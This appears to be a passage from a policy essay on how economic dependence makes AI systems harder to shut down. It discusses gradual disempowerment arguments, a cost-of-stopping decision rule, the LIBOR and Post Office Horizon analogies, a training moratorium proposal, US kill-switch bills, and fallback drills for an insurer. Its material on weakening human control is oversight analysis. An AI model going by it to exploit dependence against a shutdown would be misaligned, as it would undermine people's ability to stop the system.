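Suppose each of two models has a 2% chance of having to stop suddenly in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both stop that year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If half of each model's risk comes from a fault they share, the chance is just over 1%, about 25 times higher, and the insurer's backup would fail about half the times it was needed.

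### How dependence weakens control

In both cases somebody has to decide to stop the system, and may hesitate because so many people rely on it. Several recent works argue that a government or company can keep the legal power to stop an AI system, and a switch that works, yet gradually lose the practical ability to use them. The argument has five steps:

1. Competition pushes organisations to hand work to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that give it up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that once AI sets the pace of business, everyone needs more AI just to keep up.
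2. Organisations let the alternative lapse. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, sometimes before it can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".
3. Stopping therefore becomes expensive. An organisation may still have the authority and physical access to shut a system down, Sienicki and Sienicki write, but have no workable way to carry on afterwards.
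4. The people who could stop it take that cost into account. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects the immediate costs of restraint to be the most visible ones, even if the dangers of going on are greater. Investors will have bet on further progress, and AI companies will lobby for it.
5. Other institutions may not correct the problem. Voters and governments can restrain companies, but companies also influence voters and governments. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has its own reason to keep the systems running.

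The fourth step can be put as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm if it is, and C the cost of stopping. An official who wants to minimise expected losses should stop the system when:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose an AI system might cause $10 billion of harm if left running. If few people use it and stopping it costs $100 million, the official should stop it once the chance of harm reaches 1%. If half the economy has come to rely on it and stopping it costs $2 billion, the official should wait until the chance reaches 20%. The official has the same legal authority and the same means of stopping the system in both cases, but needs much stronger evidence in the second, and that evidence may arrive too late.

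LIBOR fits this pattern well. Wheatley knew the rate was faulty but advised keeping it, largely because so many contracts relied on it. The Pentagon's decision to remove Claude is evidence against the pattern, because its leaders gave the order during a war and over the objections of people who used Claude every day. Dependence delayed the removal but did not prevent it, though the leaders also knew that other companies wanted the work.

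Kulveit and colleagues go much further. They think humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their view, these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation, and they will have less reason to serve people once AI supplies those things. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and much of it concerns conditions that have never existed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress.

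Sienicki and Sienicki argue more carefully that delegation does not by itself amount to a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the skills, alternatives and institutions they need to reverse it. The more modest argument, that dependence means officials need more evidence before they act, seems right. Arguing that the loss is permanent also requires explaining why nobody could ever rebuild an alternative, and the case for that is much weaker.

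### Reasons to doubt the argument

Competition between AI suppliers keeps substitutes available, as it did for the Pentagon, and gives a supplier less power over its customers because they can leave. This helps when one company's model is at fault. But competition also makes it harder for customers to keep the option of working without AI, which is the only substitute if every model has the fault. An insurer that pays for spare human assessors, for example, has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

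Critical services already plan for failures. Hospitals and power companies have backup systems, and financial firms in Britain and the EU must have exit plans for important suppliers. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed better safety procedures over time, but add that institutions can improve and still fall behind.

Many outage plans are weak because, like the old LIBOR fallbacks, they assume the same system will come back. A hospital that can work from paper records for a night may not be able to do so for three months.

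The most hopeful objection is that dependence gives users a reason to demand safety. A company whose business depends on a model wants to know that the model is reliable. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their systems will win customers from those who can't.

That is probably true of faults that hurt the customer. The insurer would pay for a model that resists fraud. It would have much less reason to pay for protection against a model that helps a stranger attack a power grid, because the insurer would bear little of the loss. If a regulator wanted to stop the model on those grounds, the insurer might well lobby to keep it.

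### Horizon, a system that stayed

The British Post Office's Horizon software shows how long an organisation can keep using a system after people learn of its faults. Horizon is an accounting and till program from Fujitsu, not an AI system, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Faults in the software could make a branch appear short of money. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran most branches had to make up the difference, and many were charged with theft or false accounting.

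Fujitsu's European head told a public inquiry in 2024 that the company had known of bugs in Horizon from the start. But the Post Office insisted for years that the system was reliable, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to it. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version had not been "remotely robust". Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024. The inquiry's first report, in 2025, found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. By then compensation had passed £1 billion.

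Post Office branches were still using Horizon in 2026, and the Post Office had extended its contract with Fujitsu to March 2027. The Post Office had tried to build a replacement itself, but the project ran late and far over budget, and in 2025 it switched to buying one. More than 11,000 branches used Horizon for transactions from stamp sales to bank deposits, so switching it off without a replacement would have closed their counters.

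Dependence on Horizon explains why the Post Office kept the software, but it does not explain the prosecutions well. The Post Office could have kept Horizon running and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft. That would have closed no branches, but it would have cast doubt on past convictions and on the money the Post Office had already collected. According to the same High Court judgment, the version in use by 2019 was also much better than the original, so keeping a faulty system while repairing it was not absurd.

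An organisation that can't remove a system quickly can therefore still reduce the harm quickly by restricting what it uses the output for. For example, the insurer could keep using its model to draft letters but stop relying on it to accuse customers of fraud.

### Halting development while use continues

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to restrain AI without taking it away from those who already use it. Governments would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing, but companies could still run the models they had already trained. To enforce the ban, governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory, and check that other countries were doing the same.

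Governments would also have to restrict some research, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, about 3,700 could do it in the same time three years from now at the slow rate. At the fast rate, one chip would be more than enough, and monitoring large data centres would no longer help.

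The plan is attractive because it keeps C in the earlier formula small. The insurer would process claims as before, and no one would have to retrain assessors or rewrite software. The main losers would be those who had counted on better models, such as investors in new data centres and patients hoping for faster medical research. A government could therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need for switching off existing systems.

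American bank regulators did something similar when they stopped new LIBOR contracts but let old ones run on. Dependence on LIBOR shrank while the authorities waited, because the old contracts matured. But under Barnett's plan, dependence on a model could still grow after training stopped, because the model could gain new users every day and old users could give it more work.

A rule modelled more closely on the LIBOR deadline would also restrict new uses. Organisations could keep using AI for existing tasks, but would have to show that they had a fallback before giving it another critical one. Existing tasks would need a review date because, unlike a five-year loan, they have no set end date.

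The plan also relies on inspectors to tell training from ordinary use. Barnett says the tools for this still have to advance beyond prototypes. If rival governments did not trust the tools, they might have to disconnect the chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips were disconnected. That would also shut down existing systems and eliminate most of the saving.

Most importantly, the plan assumes that the models already in use are safe enough to keep. Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes one that could do much to help build a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. Once such a model exists, a ban on training comes too late, and governments would have to control who runs it.

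That is much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest openly released models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. If the model were already public, stopping its use might be practically impossible.

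### Powers proposed in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to stop dangerous models, but none had become law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a catastrophic incident. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the penalty for defying an order at up to $20 million a day. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines, according to an article on his office's website.

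Three other bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The table compares the powers in all four bills and what each offers people who depend on a model. The FRONTIER Act entry describes the July version, which its sponsor has since revised.

| Bill | Main power over models | Help for dependent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Slow, suspend or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident | Lists a move to a backup system or earlier version |
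| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None in the official summary |
| MONITOR Act | Withhold the approval a model needs before release | None in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |
| SAFE AI Act | Halt a dangerous model, block a release or limit how fast capabilities grow | None in the sponsors' statement |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, describes the emergency power as a targeted power for "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power would apply almost at once, but most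 other measures would take 18 months to start.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the company's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

Only the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) seems to deal with dependence directly. Its possible measures include moving a dependent operation "to a backup system or an earlier version," and it mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the bill wouldn't create the backups, and the shutdown standards that the department would publish would be voluntary. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about whether businesses could keep operating.

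Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding of danger, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, but the summary mentions no such right for the developer's customers.

These limits protect developers from an indefinite ban, but they make it hard for the insurer to plan. If it began moving to another model on the first day, it would finish on day 91, but a provisional order might have lapsed on day 45. If a final order followed, the model could be unavailable for 135 days. The insurer would have to guess whether to pay for the move or wait, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude.

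The same summary calls for outside verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model's benefits grow as more people rely on it, so this test could allow more risk from the systems that would be hardest to remove. Reviewing a model before release, as the MONITOR and SAFE bills propose, avoids much of this problem because no customers depend on the model yet.

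### Making a fast stop bearable

Fallbacks make stopping an AI system less disruptive, so officials can act on weaker evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend having independent backups, spare capacity and procedures for working under degraded conditions in place before a crisis.

The insurer's first step is to decide which work can wait. Suppose it has kept ten clerks in practice at deciding claims by hand, and together they can handle 200 of the 1,000 that arrive each day. If the model stops for 30 working days and the clerks take claims in order of arrival, 24,000 claims will pile up, including some from people who can't get to work without a car.

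Now suppose that 150 of each day's claims are urgent, 600 are small, and 250 are neither. The clerks handle all the urgent claims and 50 of the 250. The insurer pays the small ones under a simple written rule and checks a sample later. That leaves only 200 claims a day, or 6,000 after 30 days. If the rule overpays by $50 per claim on average, the insurer loses $30,000 a day, which it could probably afford for a month.

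This fallback would work well if the model had leaked customers' data. It would be a bad choice if fraudsters had learned to fool the model with altered photographs, because they could submit thousands of small false claims and the insurer would pay those too under the rule. The insurer needs a second plan for that case, perhaps paying only customers with a long record and confirming the damage with repair shops by telephone.

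A written plan may also fail in ways its authors did not expect. The insurer could test it by switching off all its AI for one working day each quarter, without telling the clerks the date. That is four days out of about 250, and the model could clear most of the leftover claims afterwards. A drill might reveal that:

- the program that estimates repair costs relies on a hidden model and has stopped too;
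- clerks can't find the policy documents without AI search;
- the only manager with authority to stop the system is on holiday.

A one-day drill is a poor test of a stop that lasts for months, because over that time staff get tired and make more mistakes, and customers become less patient. An occasional exercise of a week or two in one region would be a better test, though it would cost more and might annoy some customers.

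If the fault came with the latest update, going back to an earlier version of the model is faster than any of this. That only works while the supplier still runs the old version, and it doesn't help with a fault that every version has.

Some work has no adequate fallback. An emergency call centre can't let calls wait for a month, and it may be unable to hire enough people at short notice. In such cases, it is sensible to limit the AI's role from the beginning. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest separating analysis from action, so that a capable system can recommend a step without the authority to take it. The centre could let AI transcribe calls and suggest a response while trained staff decide where to send ambulances. If the AI stopped, the staff could carry on, though more slowly.

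Fallbacks cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. If the insurer's ten clerks each cost $60,000 a year, and all of that is extra expense, the fallback adds $600,000 a year, or $2.40 for each of its 250,000 annual claims. A rival without spare clerks could undercut it by that amount, so few insurers will keep a fallback for long unless their supervisor requires all of them to have one and tests it with drills.
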